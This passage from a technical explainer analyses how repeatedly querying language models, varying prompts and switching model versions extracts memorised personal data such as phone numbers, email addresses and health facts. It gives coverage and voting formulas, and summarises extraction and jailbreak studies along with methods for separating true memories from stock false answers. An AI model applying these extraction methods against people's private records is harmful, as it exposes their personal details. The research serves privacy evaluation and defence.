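Whether the ceiling protects anyone depends on how well the attacker knows the baseline. If models trained without the record always answered "yes" 55% of the time in Case C, an attacker with unlimited samples could distinguish 60% from 55% with certainty. But training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data can answer "yes" at different rates. Suppose the rate averages 60% with the record and 55% without it, with a standard deviation of five percentage points in each case.

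Steinke shows that, for normally distributed noise, the average log ratio is the squared gap divided by twice the variance. With unlimited answers, only the training noise remains, so the average is 5² / (2 × 5²), or 0.5. With fewer answers, sampling noise adds to the variance.

| Answers to one prompt | Average log ratio, baseline known exactly | Average log ratio, training shifts the rate by 5 points |
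|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 51 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.5 |

The right-hand column behaves like RAPPOR because training acts as fixed noise that sampling can't remove. This real effect is the best case for the idea that a model's errors protect people against repeated questions. But nobody sets the probability that training will store a false phone number, whereas RAPPOR's designers set that probability for its stored answers. If the model has memorised a number well, there may be no error to store. In Case A, the baseline could explain the result only if random variation in training lifted one particular number out of ten million to a 10% share.

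Removing the sampling noise also doesn't make a model private. A provider could use greedy decoding, or save the first answer and repeat it to everyone who asks. Repeating the question would then teach an attacker nothing more, as with the insurer's stored count. But the insurer added noise before storing the count, whereas the chatbot's repeated answer might be the true number.

### What other prompts add

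An attacker who has reached the ceiling for one prompt can try another. Each wording has its own output distribution, so a fact that is improbable under one may be likely under another. More and colleagues tested this by giving Pythia models passages from their training data to complete. Minor changes, such as shortening the prompt or putting random characters in front of it, helped extract over 20% more data. Longer prompts generally worked better, but the models reproduced some passages only when given shorter ones.

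Steinke and Ullman warn that fixing the noise, so that a repeated question always gets the same answer, doesn't solve the underlying problem, because an attacker can ask many sufficiently different questions whose answers all depend on the same data. A chatbot that always gave the same false answer to "What is her phone number?" might still fill in the correct number when asked to complete a copied contact page, or name her when given the number.

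All prompts together are also limited to what the weights reveal about the training data. More and colleagues argue that, in practice, even many prompts can't make a model output arbitrary facts, so a successful extraction is evidence that the model learned the fact. They cite experiments in which even optimised prompts failed to bring out knowledge that a model lacked. This is reassuring for people whose records the model never learned, but if it has memorised someone's number, the weights may contain the whole number.

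A new prompt nevertheless gives an attacker less information than a new coin flip would, because every answer comes from the same weights. If training attached a wrong diagnosis to someone's name, eleven rewordings may produce that diagnosis eleven times. Suppose the model gives the same wrong diagnosis under nearly every wording for 15% of the people an attacker asks about. A majority vote would then be wrong for at least roughly 15% of people, however many wordings the attacker tried. Someone who treated the eleven answers as independent would be far too confident. The composition limit would still hold, since it allows for the worst case, but the attacker would learn much less than it permits.

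Switching to another version of the model changes some of these fixed errors, much as a second account gives a RAPPOR user a second permanent answer. More and colleagues took 2,000 pieces of personal information from Pythia's training data and gave the models the text that came just before each one. The best single model produced the right detail 22.16% of the time. At least one of several model sizes produced it for 30.97% of the details, and at least one of several training stages did for 33.07%. If five models each had an independent 22% chance, at least one would succeed about 71% of the time. The smaller models are weaker, so the fair figure would be somewhat lower, but the gap suggests that the models mostly succeed and fail on the same details.

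## How much more private text appears when a model is asked many times?

Coverage is the chance that at least one of n answers is right. If each answer is independently right with probability p, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The same formula gives the number of questions an attacker needs. Coverage is at least P when (1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − P. Taking logarithms gives a minimum n of log(1 − P) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

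| Chance that one answer is right | Questions for 50% coverage | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Case A) | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 2% (Case B) | 35 | 149 | 228 |
| Blind guess among 10,000 numbers | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Blind guess among 10 million numbers | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million |

When p is small, 95% coverage takes about 3/p questions. At 500 questions a minute, an attacker reaches it in 18 seconds in Case B. With a model that was not trained on the number, the attacker would need an hour if it guessed among the 10,000 numbers that exist in the town, and about six weeks if it guessed among all ten million. High coverage is therefore a sign of memorisation only if the attacker reached it much faster than guessing would allow.

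### What a single answer misses

Hayes and colleagues built a measure of memorisation on this formula. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix, which the model has to reproduce exactly. The passage is "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if n independent tries have at least a probability p of producing the suffix at least once. (Their p is the P above.)

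The researchers can calculate the chance that a suffix appears within n tries without running them all. They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the suffix's tokens to get the chance per try, then apply the formula. As a check, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

The main experiment used 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, an American energy company. These emails are part of the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and sampling drew from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling could extract at most 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

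Extraction has a maximum because a passage with even one true token ranked 41st or lower can never appear. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, saw the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where extraction with k at 40 levelled off at about 1.5% of passages, even after 100,000 tries. Like fixed noise, this limit doesn't weaken with repetition. But it doesn't protect someone whose details rank in the top 40 at every token.

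With few tries, random sampling can extract less than greedy decoding. On Pythia 2.8B, an attacker who wants an even chance of extracting each passage needs more than 17 tries to match the greedy rate, and one who wants to be 99.9% sure needs more than 169. With fewer than ten tries, hardly any passage is extractable with high probability. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a provider could keep extraction low by limiting the number of queries. The limit would have to be far below 500 queries a minute, and the provider would also have to control the sampling settings, since a user who can set the temperature to zero gets the greedy rate with one query.

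Other models show a similar pattern. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested Meta's Llama and OPT models, partly on short targets such as the names of people and organisations. They count a passage as leaked after n tries if the model's chance of producing it on each try is above 1/n. By the coverage formula, such a passage has at least a 63% chance of appearing at least once in n tries. Random sampling leaked more than greedy decoding after 3 to 81 tries, and within about 20 in all but one case. With 30 tries, the usual single-query rate understated the leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

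Testing with a single answer can also make the wrong model look riskier. In the Enron experiment, greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data. With repeated sampling, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of tries.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pythia 2.8B would produce even unseen text if asked often enough, using 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection. With 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The share of unseen emails with even a 10% chance of appearing stayed at practically zero until 50,000 tries.

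The control is convincing for 50-token passages, but less so for private facts. A phone number has only a few tokens, so chance matches are much more likely, and a yes-or-no answer about someone's health will match by chance almost immediately. Spam also differs from office email, which may account for some of the gap.

### From passages to personal details

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) measured coverage for contact details directly. They tried to extract the email addresses of 308 people in the Enron emails from GPT-J 6B, an open model also trained on the Pile. They chose addresses that all had different domains (the part after the @), because a model can guess an address more easily once it has seen a colleague's. For some attacks, they assumed that the attacker already knew the details of 64 other people.

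| What the attacker uses | Queries per person | Success of the best single query | Success at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| The name and other people's addresses as examples | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| The name and a prompt optimised on other people's addresses | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% |
| The name and training text about someone else | 256 | 8.8% | 26.0% |
| The same, with more variations | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% |
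| The training text just before the address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% |
| That text and an optimised prompt | 123 | 22.7% | 31.2% |

The name-only attack used four wordings, such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is", and sampled 64 answers to each. The attack that used the text just before the address also sampled its answers, and the paper gives its result as 39.0% in one place and 33.6% in another. The other attacks used greedy decoding and varied the prompt. Optimising a prompt requires access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

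The name-only result also shows that the risk varies widely between people. The 256 answers covered 43 of the 308 people, or 14%. If every address had a 2.6% chance per answer, they would have covered 99.9%. A few people's addresses must therefore come up easily, while most have a chance close to zero, even with repeated questioning. Someone whose true address made up 2% of the answers, as the true number does in Case B, would almost certainly be among the 43.

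The remaining 265 people aren't necessarily safe. An address with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer has about a one in thirteen chance of not appearing in any of 256 answers, and further questions would probably reveal it.

Phone numbers were much harder to extract. Among 436 people, the name-only attack's success rate rose from 0.2% (one person) to 0.5% (two people). When the prompt contained the training text just before the number, success rose from 4.1% to 11.7%. Nakka and colleagues point out that a phone number has no connection to its owner's name, whereas an email address often contains it. Some of the extracted addresses may therefore be partly good guesses.

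Email addresses and phone numbers both became easier to extract after further training on the Enron emails. The name-only attack then found 58.1% of the addresses and 11.2% of the phone numbers at least once in 256 queries, compared with 20.8% and 2.5% for the best single query.

Repeated questions can also make a defence look less effective. The same study compared two versions of Llama 7B, one trained on the original Enron emails and one on a copy from which software had removed personal details. With one name-only query, this scrubbing cut the extraction rate for email addresses by two thirds, from 10.7% to 3.5%. With 256 queries, it cut the rate by less than half, from 30.2% to 17.2%. A developer who tested only single answers would overestimate how much the scrubbing helped.

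In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the 100 tokens that came before each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers, and allowed 10,000 tries for each. With an ordinary model of 1.1 billion parameters, which they had also trained on the Enron emails, 213 email addresses but only 5 phone numbers each had at least an even chance of appearing within those tries. Only 139 email addresses and 3 phone numbers had at least a 99% chance.

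A diffusion model fills in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One with the same size and training had a 50% chance of producing only 16 of the addresses and none of the phone numbers. Luo and colleagues also found that, for diffusion models, each increase in the number of queries added less than the one before.

### Changing the question or the model

An attacker can also raise coverage by varying the prompt. If the answers are independent and the prompts have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of producing the private fact, coverage is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so it can be high even if only one prompt works well. The same applies to asking different versions of a model.

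More and colleagues call a passage "composite discoverably memorized" if at least one combination of model and prompt produces it. They tested this on 100,000 passages from Pythia's training data, varying the length of the prompt, the size of the model and the stage of training. Combining any two of these extracted two to three times as much as their standard attack. Combining all three extracted more, but with diminishing gains.

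Tiwari and Suh found that between 30% and 42% of their sequences were easier to extract with a smaller model or a shorter prompt. An attacker therefore has good reason to keep trying older and smaller models.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces extraction, but combining attacks can cancel the benefit. When More and colleagues attacked Pythia models trained without duplicates, the combined attack extracted about as much as the best single attack did from the ordinary models.

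Rewording the prompt has limits. Removing or masking random words in it made extraction much less successful, although it occasionally revealed something new. Many of these prompts also consist of exact training text, which an attacker looking for a stranger's phone number may not have.

### The cost of extraction in bits

Liu and colleagues measure how many queries an attacker needs to extract the easiest target, rather than how much an attacker gets from a fixed number of queries. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b tries on average to extract any protected passage of at least l tokens. Here b is −log₂ of the chance of extracting the easiest such passage in a single try, so each additional bit doubles the required number of tries.

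If the phone number in Case A were the easiest target, b would be 3.3 bits, or 10 tries on average. In Case B it would be 5.6 bits, or 50 tries. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs about three times the average, which is roughly the 29 and 149 tries calculated above. Like epsilon, b describes the worst case. If greedy decoding can reproduce even one protected passage, b is zero for the whole collection, even if the other passages are much harder to extract.

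The chance of producing the passage on each try depends on the sampling settings, so Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds for any temperature and any k. If the true token ranks third, two other tokens are at least as probable, so its probability can't exceed 1/3. In general, a token of rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, and the chance of the whole passage is at most the product of these fractions.

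In the passage that Pythia 12B missed with greedy decoding, one true token ranked second and the rest ranked first, so the limit is 1/2, or one bit. The 16.2% chance that Hayes and colleagues calculated equals 2.6 bits. To reach the limit, an attacker would have to know the rank of every true token and adjust the settings at each step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no realistic attacker could do this, so the limit is deliberately pessimistic.

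The estimate also depends on what the service reveals. If it shows the probabilities of the m most likely tokens, Liu and colleagues assume the worst case of 1/r for a true token among them. For any other token, they use its ordinary probability. When they compared services, Google's Gemini showed probabilities for the top 20 tokens and let users adjust the sampling, Anthropic's Claude allowed adjustments but showed no probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5 offered neither.

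Another test measured how much such limits help, using passages from a collection of books. With the original Llama-3.1-8B, 20% of the passages would take at most about four billion tries (32 bits) to appear. Training the model to follow instructions and avoid reciting text lowered this share to 0.4%, and restricting what the service reveals lowered it to 0.03%.

A low bit count alone doesn't prove that the model memorised anything. Liu and colleagues found passages that were easy to extract even though the model had not trained on them, and short passages were the hardest to attribute. In Case C, a "yes" takes 0.7 bits with the person's record and would take 0.9 bits without it, so the record makes almost no difference. In Case A, the record lowers the count from 23.3 bits, the figure for a blind guess, to 3.3. The difference of 20 bits is the log ratio of 13.8 from the comparison with randomised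 response, expressed in base 2.

### How far the numbers apply to current models

The extraction rates above come from old or small open models. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia from 2023, and even the 2026 experiments by Liu and Luo used models of at most 8 billion parameters. These rates show how repetition affects coverage, but they aren't estimates for the chatbots people use now.

Current models could memorise any one record less because they train on much more text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies and other texts into training data a known number of times. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset, so a password that appears once is memorised less well from a larger dataset. Llama 3's training data was roughly fifty times the size of Pythia's. But larger models memorise more, as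 the Enron results show, and the training data may contain many copies of popular web pages.

Chatbots are also trained to refuse requests for personal details, but Nakka and colleagues tested only models without this training. Refusals lower coverage if the model keeps refusing. Safeguards don't always prevent recitation, though. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Ahmed and colleagues extracted large parts of copyrighted books from production models.

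Somewhat newer models still output phone numbers. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B the web text that came before each of 3,000 phone numbers and took one answer per prompt. The model produced 285 of the numbers correctly. They didn't measure how many more would appear with repeated sampling.

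### A true answer on a long list

A list of all ten million seven-digit numbers includes the phone number of everyone in town, so its coverage is 100%, but it doesn't breach anyone's privacy because a reader would still have to find the right number. More and colleagues checked their results against the training data, and they note that a real attacker would need resources to check answers as well as to generate them.

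Nakka and colleagues also describe the answers from repeated queries as only candidates. In one experiment, an attacker used each batch of extracted addresses to improve the next attack, which raised the average success rate from 4–7% to 8–11% over ten rounds. But the attacker had to know which addresses were right, for instance by emailing them.

Without such a check, the false answers can easily outnumber the true ones. When Nazare and colleagues translated their prompts into French, Qwen2.5 7B gave a phone number in 2,443 answers, and 54 were correct. These answers concern many different prompts, but a long list of answers about one person can also be mostly false. After 149 questions in Case B, the attacker has a 95% chance of having seen the true number. On average, those 149 answers include the true number three times, the stock false number 12 times, and other false numbers 134 times.

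## When does voting find the true value, and when does it confirm a false one?

The obvious way to pick one number from such a list is to take the most common one, choosing at random if there is a tie. An attacker asks the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and copies the phone number from each answer. They discard refusals, remove spaces and hyphens so that different ways of writing a number match, and count each remaining answer as one vote.

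Computer scientists call this voting method self-consistency and developed it for reasoning problems. A sum can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers tend to differ while correct ones agree. Whether voting also works for phone numbers depends on how often the model repeats the same false number.

### What the count converges on

As the answers accumulate, each number's share of them approaches the probability that the model gives it. The vote therefore converges on the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the result for the truth against one false candidate. The chance that the truth gets more votes tends to 1 if it is more probable than the false candidate, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if they are equally probable.

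The majority attack on the coin survey works because the designer made the true answer more probable than the false one. A language model's training doesn't guarantee that the true answer will be more probable.

If the most probable answer to a question is wrong but the right one has some chance of appearing, more sampling therefore pushes coverage towards 100% and the accuracy of the vote towards zero. Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting accuracy using 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45% and hardly improved after about 64 answers.

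Voting finds the true value when it is the most common answer, even if most answers are wrong. In the same data, the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where the wrong answers were so scattered that none was as common as the right one. For the same reason, voting finds the true number in Case A, where it makes up 10% of the answers and a false number makes up 5%.

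Better models narrow the gap between coverage and voting but don't close it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, while coverage, the share of cases in which at least one of the 16 answers was right, was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the 16 answers included the right one only 43% of the time.

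Another attempt to correct the vote used eight more answers from the same model and changed the result if at least five agreed on a different answer. This rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and running them corrected more errors than it introduced, perhaps because running a program adds information that another sample doesn't. Dialing a phone number is the nearest equivalent way to check it.

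### How many answers the truth needs

Suppose the true value has probability p₁ and the most likely false candidate has probability p₂. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers by scoring each new sample +1 if it is the first, −1 if it is the second and 0 otherwise. If the first answer is the true value and the second is the false candidate, the total is the true value's lead.

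The average score per answer is p₁ − p₂. The average of the squared score is p₁ + p₂, because both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the variance is p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)². After n answers, the expected lead is n times the average score, and its standard deviation is the square root of n times the variance. The lead is positive with the desired confidence once its expected value is at least z standard deviations, where z is 1.645 for 95%. Solving for n gives

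n ≈ z²(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (p₁ − p₂)².

In Case A, the variance is 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475 and the squared gap is 0.0025. Their ratio is 59, and multiplying it by 1.645² gives about 160 answers. If the strongest false candidate appeared in 9% of answers instead of 5%, the attacker would need about 5,100 answers.

| True value | Strongest false candidate | Answers for 95% confidence that the truth leads | Chance that it leads after 500 answers |
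|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 13 | almost 100% |
| 10% (Case A) | 5% | 160 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 9% | 5,100 | 70% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,600 | 82% |
| 2% (Case B) | 8% | no number is enough | under 0.01% |

At 500 questions a minute, Case A takes about 20 seconds and the version with a 9% rival takes about ten minutes. A close rival therefore delays the attacker but doesn't stop them. Even a true number that makes up 1% of the answers can win the vote within a few minutes if every false number is much less common.

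In Case B, each additional answer tends to make the attacker more certain of the wrong number. The stock false number leads the true one with 95% confidence after about 70 answers. After 149 answers, the attacker has a 95% chance of having seen the true number, but that number has less than a 1% chance of being ahead. A model trained with differential privacy could produce the same result, because the stock number doesn't depend on this person's record.

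The formula covers only one rival. If the false answers in Case A were split evenly among 18 numbers with 5% each, any of them could get more votes than the true number by chance. To keep the total chance of failure at 5%, the attacker could allow each rival a 5%/18 chance of winning, which raises z to about 2.8 and the number of answers to about 450. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound that holds for any finite number of rivals. For a five-point lead and ten million possible numbers, the bound guarantees 95% confidence after about 15,300 answers, or half an hour of questions. This worst-case figure is far more than Case A would need.

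The formula also assumes that the attacker chooses n in advance. An attacker who watches the counts and stops as soon as one number pulls ahead will be wrong more often, because a weaker candidate can easily lead at first by chance. The method of Ota and colleagues remains valid whenever the user stops. It tests one answer chosen beforehand. A score starts at 1, rises by a fixed fraction whenever that answer appears and falls by the same fraction whenever its rival does. For an error rate of at most 5%, the score must reach 60, and a further check covers rivals that haven't appeared yet.

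In Case A, the best fraction is one third, and with it the score takes about 480 answers on average to reach 60. In Case B, the score for the stock false number would reach 60 after about 210. Ota and colleagues state that their guarantee concerns the most probable answer and is "distinct from answer correctness".

A lower temperature lets the leading number win the vote in fewer samples, whether or not that number is true. If the model drew the entire number in one step, halving the temperature would increase the true number's lead in Case A from 2:1 to 4:1, and the false number's lead in Case B from 4:1 to 16:1. Models actually draw a number in several steps, so the temperature can also change which number leads. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models gave an even larger share of their hallucinations with high certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

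In Case C, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time for this person and 55% of the time for comparable names. That five-point gap is the only evidence, and voting discards it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) notes that with two possible answers, repetition favours whichever is already more likely. "Yes" therefore wins with 95% confidence after about 65 answers for this person and about 270 for comparable names. An attacker who reports only the winner would conclude that everyone with such a name has the illness. The attacker can detect the gap only by keeping the counts and comparing them with a baseline.

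### A test on real addresses and phone numbers

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested voting on personal details by collecting five answers per person from the ChatGPT of that time. The "frequent" email addresses belonged to Enron employees and ended in @enron.com, while the "infrequent" ones came from the same emails but had other domains. The university details came from computer science professors' web pages.

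| Detail | People | Right without voting | Right with voting | True value among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent Enron addresses | 88 | 42.0% | 59.1% | 78.4% |
| Infrequent addresses | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| University addresses | 50 | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Enron phone numbers | 300 | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| University phone numbers | 50 | 0% | 0% | not reported |

For the frequent addresses, voting raised the number of correct results from 37 to 52. The true address was among the five answers for 69 people, but voting selected a different answer for 17 of them. When Li and colleagues instead had ChatGPT choose from its own five answers, 51 results were correct.

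Voting could not find the true value for any of the infrequent addresses, because none of ChatGPT's five answers for each person was correct, although it produced something in the format of an email address for 98 of the 100 people. The 500 answers were enough to rule out all but small probabilities of a correct answer. If that probability had averaged 0.6%, at least one answer would have been right about 95% of the time.

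Voting found no correct phone numbers either, though ChatGPT gave a number for 101 of the 300 people in the Enron emails. In 13 cases, an answer shared a run of at least six digits with the true number, but a matching area code and local exchange could account for that.

The model is from 2023 and the samples are small, so these percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. Five answers are also too few to rule out a successful vote in a longer attack. In Case A, the true number would appear at least twice among five answers only 8% of the time, although 160 answers would usually be enough to find it. The zero for phone numbers therefore shows only that ChatGPT didn't often give the true numbers.

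The model may have guessed some of the correct addresses from the person's name, as in the tests by Nakka and colleagues. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) uses guesses built from name patterns as a chance baseline for Enron addresses.

### Votes that lower accuracy

Nobody seems to have measured how often a false answer leads the vote on private facts with hundreds of answers per person, but there is good evidence from other questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, August 2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna then compared the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers with that of a single answer.

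| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average slightly, because a gain can be much larger than a loss. If a model chooses the right option 40% of the time and each of two wrong options 30% of the time, voting over many samples raises its accuracy on that question to nearly 100%, a gain of nearly 60 points. If it chooses the right option 20% of the time and a wrong option leads, voting lowers its accuracy by at most 20 points, so it takes about three such losses to cancel one such gain.

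Bahuguna had predicted that voting would hurt on at least a third of the questions before analysing 151 of the 198, and the result also held on those 151. But the Llama model barely beat the 25% expected from guessing, so it is not surprising that wrong options often led. Qwen is the stronger example. Both models are small, and neither is a reasoning model.

GPQA's multiple-choice format matters more for privacy. The examiners wrote only three wrong options per question and made them plausible, so wrong votes can't spread across many answers. A phone number has millions of possible wrong values, so a false one is much less likely to get the most votes by chance. A yes-or-no question about someone's health is more like a GPQA question, because it has only one possible wrong answer.

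*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some support for this distinction. In the study, 53 people drew 50 answers per question from three versions of GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured how well the winning answer's share of the votes predicted whether that answer was right, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The figures were 0.20 to 0.38 for GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 for AIME. Each model had a higher figure on AIME, where confident errors often did not settle on a single wrong number.

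Strong agreement was still unreliable on GPQA. In 77% of cases, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same option at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases the option was wrong. For 28% of the questions, everyone who tested the model got a confident wrong answer, so asking again or having someone else ask would not have exposed the error.

Newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors can be just as stable. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues (not the group who wrote about the right to be forgotten) that tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly. In 60% of the errors, the model was at least 80% consistent across rewordings of the question, and most of these errors were identical in every version.

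An attacker might try to improve the vote by weighting each answer by the model's confidence. Bahuguna tested one possible weight, the odds of Qwen's chosen option against the next best at the moment of answering. These odds were extremely high even for samples that disagreed with the winning answer, with a median of at least 780 million to one. Among samples for the same question, the odds did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

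### The same signal in hallucination detectors

Developers use repeated sampling to detect hallucinations. Ding notes that two well-known methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, rely on agreement between samples. They treat an answer as suspect if it changes when the question is repeated, and as probably sound if it stays the same. An attacker who votes makes the same assumption, and can use the same low-effort check to look for a memorised phone number.

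*HalluScan* (2026) describes computing semantic entropy by sampling K answers and grouping those with the same meaning. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other. A group containing a share p of the answers adds −p log p to the entropy. The entropy is zero if all the answers have the same meaning and reaches its maximum, log K, if they all differ in meaning. The detector divides the entropy by log K to get a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most suspicious.

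Suppose the program collects 100 answers in each of two cases. In Case A, ten answers give the true number, five give the most common false number, and the other 85 are all different. The semantic entropy score is 0.93. In Case B, two answers give the true number, eight give the most common false number, and the other 90 are all different. The score is 0.96. The detector would treat both cases as hallucination, although the most common answer is true in Case A and false in Case B. Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers are, but the attacker only needs to know which answer is most common. A "probable hallucination" warning on Case A would be correct for 90% of the answers and still not protect the person.

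Detectors of this kind also miss false answers that the model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's hallucinations on a set of reading questions. The entropy of those samples is zero, just as it would be if the model gave the same correct answer every time.

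*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning. It measured how often semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a more suspicious score than a right one, where 50% is no better than chance. The rate was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples, depending on the model and the questions, and 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors.

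Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If private facts follow the same pattern, a larger model would give fewer of the scattered false numbers that voting easily rules out, and a larger share of its false numbers would be repeated often enough to win the vote.

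Comparing different models can expose some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's smaller comparison is less encouraging. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. Two models would also agree on an outdated phone number if both had learned it from the same web page.

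## What else separates a memory from a guess?

Voting uses only the most frequent answer, but the counts contain other evidence. If a model guessed at random among ten million seven-digit numbers, any two of its answers would have a one in ten million chance of matching. A number that keeps coming back therefore needs an explanation other than chance.

The more answers we collect, the more likely it is that two will match by chance. Five hundred answers contain 124,750 pairs, so blind guessing would produce the same number at least twice about 1.2% of the time. The chance that any number would come up three times is about two in ten million. In 500 answers, the true number comes up about 50 times in Case A and about ten times in Case B, so chance does not explain either result.

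A model that had learned which 10,000 numbers exist in the person's town would repeat its guesses more often. Its 500 answers would contain about 12 matching pairs by chance, so an attacker should ignore pairs. But the chance of some number appearing four times would be only about 0.3%, and ten appearances would still be practically impossible.

Repetition rules out blind chance, but not a stock answer. The probability that two answers match is the sum of the squares of the answers' shares. The stock number in Case B has a share of 8%, so it alone contributes 0.64%, which is 64,000 times the rate for blind guesses. The attacker still has to find out whether the model gives a repeated number only for this person or for everybody.

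### Asking about other people

An attacker can test whether an answer is a memory or a guess by asking the same question about other names and comparing the counts. For example, they could collect 500 answers about the person in Case B and 500 more about fifty invented people from the same town.

| Number | Typical count for this person | Typical count for other names |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 10 | 0 |
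| Stock false number | 40 | 40 |
| Any one of the scattered numbers | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The stock number gets the most votes, but the model gives it just as often when asked about other people. The true number gets a quarter as many votes but comes up only for its owner, so comparing answers across people favors the true number.

The attacker needs a number that repeats in answers about this person and doesn't appear in answers about other people. Absence from the other answers isn't enough, because hundreds of scattered numbers also come up only for this person. In Case B, the true number has a 95% chance of appearing at least three times within 313 answers, which take less than 40 seconds to collect at 500 questions a minute. The stock number has a 95% chance of appearing within 36 answers about other people, which would show that it isn't specific to this person.

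The comparison fails if the false number is tied to this one name. It might be the person's old number, a namesake's number or an invented one that the model memorised in training. If the 8% number in Case B were of this kind, it would pass both tests and still rank above the true one. The choice of comparison names also matters, because a model may have different stock numbers for different countries.

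Case C, the health question, is much harder. Even if the attacker knows the baseline is exactly 55%, they need about 270 answers before this person's 60% is significantly different from it at the usual 5% error rate. With 270 answers, the test would detect a real gap of this size only about half the time. Detecting it 95% of the time takes about 1,060 answers.

Even then, the name itself could be the cause of the higher rate. Suppose the rates for comparable names average 55%, with a standard deviation of five points. About one name in six would then reach 60% with no health record behind it, and asking more questions about the same name wouldn't show whether the name or a record caused the rate.

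### Eight models and two hundred names

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) compared names in this way for 50 personal attributes, from eye colour to phone number. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok-3 and Gemini Flash 2.0, on 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. They invented the names by recombining common first names and surnames, leaving out any that belonged to real people.

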